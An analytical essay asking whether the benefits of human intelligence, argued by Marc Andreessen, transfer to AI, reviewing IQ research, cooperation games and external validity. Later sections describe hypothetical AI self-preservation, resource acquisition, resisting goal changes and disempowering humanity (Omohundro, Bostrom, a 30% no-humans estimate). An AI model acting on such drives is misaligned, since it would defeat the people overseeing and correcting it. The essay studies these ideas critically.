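# Does the benefit of human intelligence carry over to AI? Marc Andreessen's argument and the objection to it

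## What Andreessen argued and what his critics replied

Marc Andreessen (2023) opened *Why AI Will Save the World*, a long defence of artificial intelligence (AI), with the argument from human intelligence. Smarter people tend to do better in almost every part of life, and AI adds to the intelligence that people can draw on, so AI should make almost every part of life better. His critics accepted much of what he said about people but denied that it carries over to machines, which may pursue goals that no person shares.

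Andreessen is an American software entrepreneur who helped create Mosaic, an influential early web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His essay came out on 6 June 2023. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), a conversation between two partners of the firm, repeated its message about human potential ten days later. In October 2023 he made the same case about intelligence in a statement to a US Senate forum on AI. Fortune (2023) pointed out when the essay appeared that AI is core to many of the startups Andreessen invests in. That is a good reason to check his premises, but it doesn't show whether they are true.

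### The passage on intelligence

Andreessen begins with the claim that human intelligence improves a very broad range of life outcomes, which he calls "the most validated core conclusion of social science." He says thousands of studies support this but names none. He lists eighteen outcomes. Some are close to what an intelligence test measures, such as reading comprehension and learning new skills. Others go far beyond it, including longevity, parenting, resolving conflicts, seeing things from another person's perspective, and satisfaction with life. These broader outcomes are important to his argument because they suggest that intelligence makes people better company as well as more effective.

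Studies of this kind mostly report correlations. A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together. To compute the correlation between test scores and income, a researcher takes each person's distance from the average on both measures, in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread), multiplies the two distances, and averages the products over everyone in the sample. A correlation of 1 means that income rises with the score in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation. With any value in between, some people with high scores can still be poor. A correlation does not by itself show that high scores cause high incomes, though Andreessen writes as if they do. These correlations are also calculated only from data about people.

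Andreessen then extends the argument from individuals to the species. He says that without applied intelligence, people would still be farming for subsistence and living in mud huts, and that with it they have raised their standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. The critic Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, accepts the rise and adds that most of it came in the past hundred years. But he objects that Andreessen lists only the successes, which would make anything look good, and leaves out the use of science and mathematics to build instruments of destruction. Andreessen acknowledges a few pages later that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, but he does not add them to his earlier account of what intelligence has done.

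Andreessen then turns to AI. He writes that it gives people a chance to "profoundly augment human intelligence", and so to improve all of these outcomes and reach new ones, from medicines to star travel. Nearly all his examples pair AI with a person, such as a tutor for every child, an assistant for every adult and a collaborator for every scientist. He thinks advice to leaders may matter most, since their better decisions affect everyone they lead. He also expects well-advised commanders to fight wars with fewer needless deaths.

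In steps, the argument runs:

1. Among people, higher intelligence brings better outcomes in almost every domain of life.
2. Human intelligence, applied over thousands of years, built civilization and raised living standards enormously.
3. AI can greatly augment human intelligence, and has begun to do so.
4. Therefore AI will make the outcomes of intelligence much better than they are now.

Andreessen's argument has gaps even if machines have no ends of their own. The statistics compare individuals, while the history compares whole societies over time, and one kind of gain doesn't guarantee the other. For instance, Andreessen lists occupational status, which is partly a matter of rank, and if AI lifts everyone equally, nobody's rank improves. The history is probably better support for a general benefit, but it is a single history, and trade, law and a growing stock of written knowledge contributed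 alongside intelligence.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise that using AI gives a person the same benefits as having higher natural intelligence. This seems likely enough for diagnosing an illness or reading a contract. It is much less obvious for longevity or parenting, where the studies concern a trait that people carry from childhood, along with their health and upbringing.

### Tool or agent

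"AI will make things better" can mean two things. The augmentation claim is that AI helps people because they use it as a tool to think better. The agent claim is that a highly intelligent AI acting on its own would also bring good results.

Andreessen mostly argues that AI will augment human intelligence. He states this more loosely once, in his summary, where he says that whatever people now do with their natural intelligence can be done much better "with AI". That could mean that a surgeon operates with advice from an AI, or that the AI performs the operation instead. Some of his promises, such as curing all diseases, also fit both readings, and they are so ambitious that it is unclear how much of the thinking he expects people to do.

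In practice the difference is one of degree. A scientist who asks an AI system to check a calculation is using a tool. If she gives it a research question and returns a week later for the answer, the system has made many choices she never saw. She is still its user, and in some sense it still augments her intelligence, but the quality of the result now depends far less on her and far more on the system's goals.

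Andreessen's account of what AI is allows him to pass over this. He writes that people build, own and control AI, that it is math and code, and that evolution never primed it for a struggle to survive. So AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He calls the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a category error, meaning that the idea attributes to AI a property that things of its kind cannot have.

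This point connects the two claims. If he is right about it, every goal involved belongs to some person, the machine's intelligence can only add to human intelligence, and nobody has to defend the agent claim because there are no artificial agents. Otherwise, he also needs the agent claim, for which he has offered no separate evidence.

The step from "not alive" to "no goals" looks weak. AI researchers call a system an *optimizer* if it searches for actions that score highly on some goal. A chess program is an optimizer. It is not alive and presumably wants nothing, but it picks moves that lead towards checkmate and finds others when its opponent blocks those. Evolution can give a creature something like a goal, and training can do the same for a model. Developers adjust the model repeatedly so that it does better on a score, and what it ends up pursuing may or may not be what they intended.

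Jacobs criticised the same passage on different grounds. Andreessen describes the AI tutor as infinitely patient and compassionate early in the essay, but later describes AI as a program that feels nothing and wants nothing. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. A defender could answer that "compassionate" describes how the tutor behaves, not what it feels, and that reading seems fair. But it doesn't help Andreessen much, because if a system without feelings can be trained to act as if it were compassionate, its lack of feelings doesn't guarantee that it won't act as if it were malicious.

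### The objection

The critics start by accepting the facts about people. An intelligence test measures how well someone reasons, learns and remembers, but not what that person is trying to achieve. This omission matters little among humans because their aims are similar. Nearly everyone needs food, safety and the goodwill of others, and nearly everyone lives among neighbours, employers and courts that can punish bad conduct. Clever people therefore tend to get what they want in ways that others can accept, often by being useful to them.

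So the good outcomes in the human data have at least two sources: the ability itself, and the shared aims and constraints under which people use it. Studies of people cannot easily separate these, since almost everyone in the sample has both. Remove the shared background and what remains is capability, meaning how well a system achieves whatever goals it has or is given. Greater capability makes a system with suitable goals more helpful and a system with unsuitable goals more harmful. Whether the goals are suitable is the question of alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people want of it. No correlation between human test scores and human lives contains information about that. (Some philosophers go further and hold that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. The objection does not depend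 on it.)

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, drew the objection's central distinction on the podcast EconTalk on 27 June 2023. He agreed that more intelligence had been a great boon to humanity, but said that creating new entities that optimize for whatever targets people give them was a different matter. Mowshowitz had started a point-by-point rebuttal of Andreessen's essay but dropped it, and he credited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with writing one.

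Patel's reply is more about control than intelligence. He pointed out that AI could be more powerful than any human, and that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. Nobody in that example had bad goals, and the reactor had no goals at all. People built it, owned it and were supposed to control it, which is how Andreessen describes AI when he argues that it is not a threat. An accident like that can happen even if the machine has no will of its own, so the toaster comparison does not rule one out, even if it is sound.

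One of Patel's readers objected that Andreessen had promised to augment human intelligence and had never said that AI would be superhuman. This is largely correct as a reading of the passage on intelligence, and it limits what the critics established. They showed that the augmentation claim cannot substitute for the agent claim, but they did not refute the augmentation claim itself.

In his note on war, Jacobs raises a separate objection to the augmentation claim. Andreessen supposes that commanders kill too many people because they decide under pressure with poor information. Jacobs answers that countries at war often intend to kill, and that better advice would help them do it. Ability and good aims can therefore be separate even when a human is in charge. A tool that makes everyone more effective helps cruel people as well as well-meaning ones, so its net benefit depends on how many there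 are of each and on what stops the cruel. Andreessen treats the misuse of AI by bad people as a separate risk later in the essay, but it also belongs in his original argument, because whether smarter people produce better outcomes depends on it.

A day after the EconTalk conversation, the writer and podcast host Sam Harris released his own debate with Andreessen. *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023) lists the primary importance of intelligence, the significance of evolution and the alignment problem among its topics. Both sides can hold that intelligence matters enormously. They disagree about whether a mind that evolution did not make would have no goals, as Andreessen infers, or would have goals different from ours.

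Andreessen called such worries unscientific, asking what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. The demand is reasonable, but it also applies to the prediction that a highly intelligent AI acting alone would do good, which a correlation measured in people does not test. The objection does not imply that such an AI would do harm. If developers chose good targets, checked the results and corrected their mistakes, the prediction could turn out true for reasons unrelated to how well intelligent people fare.

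### Andreessen's later statements

By 2026, AI systems had changed more than Andreessen's position. a16z's summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), an interview posted in April, mentions advances in reasoning, coding agents and self-improvement. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In the interview, Andreessen argued that utopians and doomers alike were too optimistic about the pace of change, given the messy reality of eight billion people. That argument concerns how fast AI's effects will arrive and leaves open whether they will be good.

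In May he returned to his older argument that AI augments people, now applying it to systems that do much more of the work themselves than the chatbots of 2023 did. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, Andreessen and Rogan (2026) discussed AI agents and their effect on software, medicine and education, and Andreessen argued that people should understand AI less as a replacement technology than as "a universal layer of cognitive augmentation". A month later, in *Beyond P(doom)*, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) talked about access to expertise, and Andreessen warned that many of the biggest barriers to progress lie in regulation, policy and infrastructure.

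Andreessen also discusses intelligence in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on Evaluating Founders and AI's Consumer Surplus*, where he chooses company founders to back by their IQ, courage and drive. Podcast Digest quotes him as calling high IQ "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement, because plenty of very smart people have what he calls a clerk mentality. This is consistent with the essay, which included entrepreneurial success among its eighteen outcomes, since a correlation below 1 leaves room for other traits to matter.

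By Andreessen's own account, what a founder's intelligence achieves depends on what drives the founder. A founder who uses AI as a tool still supplies that drive. But when an AI agent works unsupervised for long stretches, much depends on what its training and instructions have led it to pursue, and we can't infer that from the record of successful founders.

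## What studies of people show about intelligence and good outcomes

Psychologists have spent more than a century testing versions of Andreessen's first step, that smarter people do better in almost every part of life. The evidence supports it well for schooling, work and survival, and much less well for happiness and dealings with other people. Most of the studies also record only what happened to the person who took the test, but an argument that AI will improve the world requires evidence of what that person's intelligence did for everyone else.

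### How psychologists measure intelligence

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. A later review of 460 data sets found the same tendency throughout, as Strenze recounts in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015). General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind a person's scores on many mental tests. Researchers infer g from the correlations between tests rather than observing it directly. An IQ score estimates g on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points.

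Intelligence test scores are stable enough to use in long studies. *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit et al., 2024) pooled studies that tested the same people more than once and found that general intelligence (g) was the most stable ability. Among adults, two scores taken more than five years apart correlate at .80 or higher.

Some critics doubt that g is anything inside the person. A safe home and good schooling could raise all of a child's test scores together, which would produce the same correlations between them. Strenze leaves this dispute open, but it matters when asking whether intelligence causes good outcomes.

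### Education, occupation and income

Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis pooled the results of earlier longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Intelligence correlated at .56 with educational attainment (about 85,000 people), .43 with occupational attainment (72,000) and .20 with income (59,000).

A correlation of .4, close to the figure for occupation, means that intelligence accounts for 16% of the variance in the outcome (.4 squared) and other factors account for the rest. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for intelligence has about a 63% chance of being in the top half for occupation, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. For income, the chance is about 56%.

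Intelligence correlates with income at .20, which only modestly improves the odds for one person but is close to the average correlation in social psychology, about .21. Parental income predicts a person's income equally well, while the correlation for conscientiousness is only .07. *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan*, a 2025 cohort study, found that childhood intelligence correlated with income and status at every stage of working life, but that years of education correlated with them more strongly.

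*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* used data from 48,558 people in four cohorts to test the common suspicion that intelligence stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of 100 or 120. The paper describes this as one of several views that persist despite a long-standing expert consensus against them. If it were true, the case for adding more intelligence would be weaker.

### Job performance

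For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence and job performance was .51, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to .31.

Employers hire selectively, so test scores vary less among employees than among applicants, and this narrower range lowers the correlation between scores and job performance. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues showed that earlier reviewers had taken the size of this adjustment from studies of applicants, where the narrowing can be severe, and applied it to studies of existing staff, where it is usually slight. About 80% of the studies were of existing staff. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports a still lower estimate of .22 for research from this century.

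Defenders of the old figure object to how these studies measure job performance. Most use supervisors' ratings, which Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue miss much of what a worker knows and can do. They report that the correlation stays near .51 when an observer instead watches people carry out set tasks. In one older collection of data, intelligence correlated at .49 with hands-on tests and at .27 with supervisors' ratings. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* adds that Sackett and colleagues ignored how complex each job was. The dispute continued in 2025, when *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, argued for keeping such tests in hiring.

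Both sides may be right about what they measured. Hands-on tests show what someone can do under observation for an hour, while a supervisor's rating reflects months of ordinary work, along with the supervisor's biases. Sackett and colleagues also mention a suggestion that the correlation fell because modern jobs involve more teamwork, which depends less on intelligence. If so, the correlation is weakest for the part of a job that involves getting on with colleagues.

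### Health, long life and happiness

The evidence on longevity is unusually good. On 4 June 1947, nearly every child in Scotland born in 1936 took the same intelligence test at school. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* (Čukić, Brett and colleagues, 2017) followed them over the next 68 years. Each additional standard deviation in score at age 11 was associated with a death rate about 20% lower, and this pattern held across the full range of scores. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, cited in *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality*, put the reduction at 24%.

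Calvin, Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, broke down the deaths in the same Scottish cohort by cause. For each standard deviation of higher childhood intelligence, the death rate was 28% lower for respiratory disease, 25% lower for coronary heart disease and 19% lower for injury. It was 18% lower for smoking-related cancers but only 4% lower for other cancers, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from how people live. *Multilevel multiverse meta-analysis indicates lower IQ as a risk factor* (2025), which covered 49 studies of more than 2.9 million people, found that lower intelligence is also linked to physical and mental illness.

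More intelligent people tend to live longer and earn more, but they are barely happier. Strenze's table of meta-analyses gives a correlation of .05 between intelligence and happiness, from 19 studies of about 2,500 people, so intelligence accounts for 0.25% of the variance in happiness.

The table below sets all eighteen outcomes on Andreessen's list against the nearest pooled evidence. Correlations without a name are from Strenze's table.

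| Outcomes Andreessen lists | Nearest evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Academic achievement, reading comprehension, learning new skills | .56 with educational attainment, .38 with learning in job training | Strong, though partly circular, since many intelligence tests include verbal items |
| Occupational status | .43 | Strong |
| Physical health, longevity | Death rate about 20% lower per 15 IQ points (Čukić and colleagues) | Strong |
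| Job performance, managing complex tasks | .22 to .51, depending on the period and the yardstick | Good, but the size is in dispute |
| Leadership | .25 with becoming a group's leader, .33 with the productivity of the group led | Moderate |
| Income | .20 | Moderate |
| Creativity, creative arts | .17 with creativity | Weak to moderate |
| Financial decision making | Moderate link with financial literacy | Indirect |
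| Conflict resolution | .07 with success in negotiation | Weak |
| Life satisfaction | .05 with happiness | Very weak |
| Entrepreneurial success, parenting, understanding others' perspectives | No estimate in these reviews | Untested here |

The financial entry is based on *The association between intelligence and financial literacy* (Callis, Gerrans and colleagues, 2023), which reviews what people know about money, not how well they handle it. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* disputes the popular belief that intelligence has nothing to do with leadership or creativity.

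So "almost every part of life" is too strong. The support is best for school, work and health and thinnest for the social outcomes.

### What the studies can show about cause

Strenze describes three explanations for why test scores predict success. Intelligence may help people solve problems in their lives. A good home may produce both the high score and the success. Or schools and employers may select people by test score, in which case a high score helps people succeed whatever the test measures.

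Intelligence still predicts success when researchers adjust for parents' education, occupation and income, and family background still predicts success when they adjust for intelligence. Strenze concludes that both matter. In the Scottish data, adjusting for childhood circumstances weakened the link between intelligence and mortality by only 10 to 26%. In a similar Scottish sample, adjusting for adult smoking and occupation weakened it by 16 to 58%. Smoking and occupation are probably part of how intelligence affects mortality, since brighter children grow up to smoke less and work in safer jobs.

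Comparing siblings is a stricter test. Brothers and sisters share parents, a home and usually a neighbourhood, so if the one with the higher score still does better, those shared advantages cannot be the reason. *More than general intelligence* cites three such studies and says that they and the longitudinal research suggest a causal effect of g on social and economic status. Siblings still differ in health, personality and about half of the genes that vary between people, so the design rules out only some of the other explanations. PsyPost's *Genetic factors drive the link between cognitive ability and socioeconomic status* describes research that traces much of the link to genes that influence both. According to the report, these genes may affect both the brain and career-building behaviour, or they may raise intelligence, which then helps with a career.

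Another method relies on the fact that children receive a random half of each parent's genes. Researchers use this to test whether people whose genes predict higher intelligence are healthier. *Genetically predicted education attainment in relation to somatic and mental health* found such links for eleven conditions, including coronary artery disease, type 2 diabetes and lung cancer. After the researchers adjusted for genetically predicted education, only the link with schizophrenia remained. Intelligence may well protect health, but largely through longer education and its effects.

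To test whether schooling raises intelligence, researchers can compare pupils from just before and just after a government raises the school-leaving age, since the two groups differ in little except time at school. According to RIOT IQ's *Exploring the Link Between IQ and Success* (2026), a page by a company that sells IQ tests, each extra year adds roughly one to five IQ points. But a year at school also brings qualifications, friends and habits, so a later gain in income or health could come from any of these rather than from higher intelligence.

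On balance, the evidence suggests that intelligence does cause better outcomes, but the effect is smaller than the raw correlations and builds up over decades. The claim that AI will bring the same benefits by augmenting people's intelligence is therefore weak for outcomes such as longevity, because an AI assistant that someone starts using at forty can't change how long they stayed in school or whether they smoked before then.

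### Benefits to other people

A person can gain from intelligence without anyone else gaining. If two candidates compete for one job and the more intelligent one gets it, a study of individual success counts that person's gain but leaves out the other's loss. Job performance is better evidence of a wider benefit, because employers and customers share in good work. The correlation of .33 between a leader's intelligence and the group's productivity is also better evidence of this.

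Strenze suggests that whole societies benefit too, because the economy should grow faster where able people get the demanding jobs, whatever their parents' position. This is plausible, but countries that allocate talent well probably also have sound courts, open markets and good schools, and it is hard to tell from comparing countries whether the growth came from these or from the allocation of talent. The proposal is also about who does which job, so it doesn't imply that a higher average level of skill would have the same effect.

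Evidence on harmful conduct is more limited. Strenze's table has a correlation of -.07 between intelligence and reoffending, from 32 studies of about 21,000 people. More intelligent offenders return to crime slightly less often, or perhaps the police catch them slightly less often. Everyone in these studies had already offended, so they don't show whether more intelligent people are less likely to commit a first crime.

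Intelligence correlates at .23 with doing useful things at work that nobody requires. Its correlation with behaviour that harms the employer or colleagues is almost zero, at -.02. Sackett and colleagues warn that findings of this sort need rechecking in light of their own corrections. As they stand, the results suggest that more intelligent employees contribute more but misbehave about as much as anyone else.

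### Experiments on cooperation

Laboratory games come closer to providing the evidence Andreessen needs, because experimenters can measure how a player's choices affect their partner. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, recruited 792 university students for a series of these games. In the main experiment, they gave the students a reasoning test and, two days later, put high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions without telling them why.

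The students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 and left the other with 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing again, and when a game ended, each player got a new partner.

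The high and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first, but a gap grew until the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%. Both groups gave similar answers when the experimenters asked why they cooperated, so goodwill does not seem to explain the gap. The low scorers more often defected right after both players had cooperated, which gained them two extra points but lost them their partner's trust.

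That is a mistake because a defector gains 2 points now but loses 23 in each later round, if the partner responds to one betrayal by defecting in every later round. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, a pair can expect three more rounds, so the expected loss is 69 points. With a 50% chance, they can expect one more round and a loss of 23 points.

Proto and colleagues also ran that second version. Apart from one session of high scorers, cooperation was low in both groups and the gap between them mostly disappeared. The researchers concluded that the more intelligent players were "not unconditional cooperators." In another game, where betraying a cooperative partner gained a player nothing even in the short run, both groups cooperated readily and equally. So intelligence helped people keep to a bargain that already benefited both sides, when they were likely to meet again.

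In ordinary life, people are less neatly separated by test score, so Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos compared separated groups with mixed ones in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022). The study had 214 participants and the same 75% chance of another round. Over roughly the first half of the session, groups of only low scorers earned about 5.6 points a round less than mixed groups and cooperated about 22% less often. Mixing raised average earnings. This is the best evidence here that one person's intelligence can benefit another, since the low scorers learned to cooperate by playing with high scorers. However, the high scorers earned less than they did among themselves and became slower to forgive a partner who had defected.

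In all these sessions the players knew nothing about each other's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) showed some of their 430 participants their own score and their partner's approximate score. In the prisoner's dilemma, which 100 of the participants played, this made the higher scorer in a pair about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the opening round. The lower scorers therefore earned less in those rounds, while the higher scorers' earnings did not change significantly.

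The same team also used a game in which two players must agree on one of two outcomes, each of which favours one of them. The favoured player got 48 points and the other 25, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The fair solution is to take turns. Once players could see each other's intelligence scores, higher scorers pressed for their own preferred outcome more often, and lower scorers got theirs less often. This didn't earn the higher scorers more, because the pairs also failed to agree more often. The players were students earning about 12 euros each, and trying to win a few more points is far from cruel. Still, the more able players used what they knew about their partners in a way that left those partners worse off.

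When the experimenters cut the smaller share from 25 points to 12, showing the scores no longer significantly reduced agreement. Lambrecht and colleagues conjecture that the weaker players had more to lose and so became less willing to give way, which discouraged the stronger players from pushing for the larger share.

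## Why a pattern among humans may not hold for machines

The students in these games had different test scores, but all were human, none had much power over the others, and all lived in a society with laws. Whether findings about people like them also apply to machines is a question of external validity, meaning whether a finding from one population or setting holds in another.

### When a finding carries over

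Medical trials raise the same question, because a company tests a drug on a few thousand volunteers and then sells it to millions of other people. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out mathematically when a result from one population can be applied to another. They complained that the existing literature mostly listed "threats", or ways a transfer can go wrong, and rarely stated the assumptions that would permit one. The same complaint applies to some of Andreessen's critics. Any new population differs from the old one somehow, so the critics have to name a difference that changes the result, rather than just point out that machines are not people.

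In the paper's simplest example, researchers run an experiment in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the answer is:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is age. do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment instead of observing who chooses it. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for probabilities in New York. The formula multiplies the result for each age group in the Los Angeles experiment by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the products.

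Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment cures 60% of people under 50 and 30% of everyone else. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the overall cure rate there is 51%. If 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, the formula predicts a cure rate of 42% in New York.

Researchers can calculate this sum only if every value of z in the new population also occurred in the old one. If the Los Angeles experiment had enrolled nobody over 90, they couldn't calculate a cure rate for people of that age, even with more data on younger people, unless they assumed something about how the effect changes with age.

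In Andreessen's argument, x is intelligence and y is a good outcome for other people. The relevant z is a set of values and constraints: care for others, similar bodies, rough equality of power, dependence on other people, and law. People vary in all of these, but within limits. Even a ruthless billionaire has only one body, can fall ill or be imprisoned, and relies on thousands of strangers for food and electricity. An AI system might run as many copies at once, have no body to lock up, and need people only while machines can't do their jobs. No study of humans includes a subject like that, so these studies provide no data for estimating P(y|do(x), z) for such a system.

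Some of the human evidence probably carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim's method rules out all transfer only when we have no reason to think the two populations share any mechanism. People and machines seem to share at least one: better prediction and planning help an agent achieve its goals. So we should expect more intelligent AI to be more effective, as more intelligent people are, but whether anyone else benefits depends on the AI's goals.

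### A worked example

In a toy model, an agent's benefit to others equals its capability multiplied by w, the weight its goals give to other people's interests. As an illustration, suppose w is 0.5 for everyone in one group and -0.2 for everyone in another, so the second group's goals run slightly against other people's interests.

| Capability | Benefit to others when w = 0.5 | Benefit to others when w = -0.2 |
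|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | -0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | -0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | -0.6 |

Capability and benefit have a correlation of 1 in the first group and -1 in the second. A researcher who studied only the first group could measure its w exactly and still not know whether w is positive or negative in the second. Andreessen appeals to thousands of studies, but if they all cover only the first group, they don't show the sign of w in the second, however many there are.

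The model doesn't show that AI is dangerous either. We could have given the second group a w of 0.9, and its members would then do more good than people of the same capability. If the inference from humans fails, we lose one reason for optimism, but w is still unknown, and both Andreessen and a pessimist would need other evidence about it.

### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument for the orthogonality thesis, which would mean that capability puts almost no limit on w. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. Someone with this skill can apply it to any end, so intelligence and final goals can in principle vary independently, like the perpendicular axes of a graph (hence "orthogonal").

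Bostrom thinks this sounds odd to us because we have only met human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, since it would have evolved. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

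He grants that a very simple system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and that an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not which are easy to build or likely to turn up.

The objection to Andreessen requires only that high intelligence doesn't guarantee goals that suit people. The studies of employees give some support to this claim even among humans, since they found that more intelligent employees harm their employers and colleagues about as often as anyone else.

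The difference between the strong and weak forms matters because many critics attack only the strong one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls it highly unrealistic that an AI told to make paperclips would turn the whole Earth into them, because that story assumes intelligence and values are completely separate. But even if the two are connected, the connection may not benefit us. In Shapira's *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, a 2026 podcast episode, the blogger known as Lumpenspace rejects orthogonality and argues that as agents become more intelligent, they increasingly want more intelligence. He is confident that a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any person) wouldn't have boring goals such as making paperclips. He also accepts that it might fill the universe with things that look horrible to us, and puts the chance that no biological humans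 remain at close to 30%. He is at ease with that outcome, but most people who hope AI will improve their lives presumably aren't.

### Why indifference might not be harmless

An AI that gave people's interests no weight (w = 0) would neither help nor harm others in the toy model, but in practice it could still do damage. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) listed tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted", including self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the case for self-protection to the example of a chess program. If its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off.

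Bostrom generalised this into the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, which he called instrumental convergence. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more towards it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, since a future self with other goals would work on something else. Better technology and more resources help with almost any project. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep recounting them, if it had no competing goal.

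Bostrom's example of the danger is an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It may cooperate with people for years because they maintain its computers. If it came to expect that it could calculate more digits in a world without people, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". It would act against people because they were using materials it could use or were able to switch it off, not because it bore them ill will.

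Thorstad (2026) objects to this argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, this does not show that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He finds that mathematical theorems about power-seeking also fail to establish the catastrophic claim.

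I think this is a strong criticism of anyone who treats catastrophe as the default, but it gives Andreessen less support. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his values, and we can't learn from studying people whether an AI has anything similar. Bostrom also notes that grabbing resources may not be worthwhile for an agent surrounded by others of similar power. Most people are roughly in that position, but a very capable AI may not be.

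### What human intelligence has meant for mice

Andreessen's eighteen outcomes are all outcomes for people. Human intelligence has also affected other species, including mice, which Mowshowitz and Russ Roberts, the host of EconTalk, talked about in their 2023 conversation. The effects on mice have been mixed. Mice have spread around the world on human ships and eaten a great deal of human grain, but people have also trapped them, poisoned them and bred them for experiments. People used their intelligence both to store grain and to make poison. How this affected mice depended on what people wanted, and people rarely considered the interests of mice.

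Liron Shapira, who hosted the debate with Lumpenspace, used mice to illustrate what can be predicted about a more intelligent newcomer. If mice could reason a little, he argued, they could expect to lose land once humans moved in, even without knowing what the humans wanted it for. Lumpenspace had mocked this style of prediction by imagining a mouse that expects humans to win at taking cheese. A mouse would probably guess wrong about human ambitions, but it could still predict the loss of land because land is useful for so many of those ambitions.

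Bostrom made a similar point about gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) replies that gorillas had no effective way to shape human behaviour, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. The animal cases show that intelligence doesn't automatically benefit bystanders, but they are poor evidence about how AI will treat the people who design it.

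### The reply that AI remains a tool

Andreessen would answer that AI has no goals, so human values still steer it. This reply is good but limited. If AI has no goals, research on humans is relevant again, and the claim that AI helps by augmenting human intelligence requires much less extrapolation from it than the claim that AI would do good as an agent itself.

The inference still goes beyond the evidence, because z includes constraints as well as values. A dictator today can't govern without soldiers, police and clerks, so he has to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems did their work, he could govern with far less cooperation. His values might stay the same, but he would no longer depend on other people and would be far more powerful than they are. No one in the IQ studies was in that situation. Even among students playing for a few euros, the higher scorers pushed harder for their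 own interests once they knew they were the more able player.

The reply also assumes that the tool does what its user meant. Bostrom allows that it might, if designers can reliably give an AI a particular goal. He says we could then predict that the AI will pursue that goal, and that it will be more resourceful the more intelligent it is. That would be a strong reason for optimism, even about AI agents that work alone. But it would depend on the designers' skill, and the correlation between IQ and income is not evidence of that skill.

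### The reply that intelligence brings moral insight

Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out for itself how to behave. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist can argue that an AI able to discover deep truths in mathematics should also be able to discover moral truths, and would then recognize that suffering is bad and that paperclips have little value. On this view, it would be strange for a machine to master moral philosophy and never use it to question its own goal.

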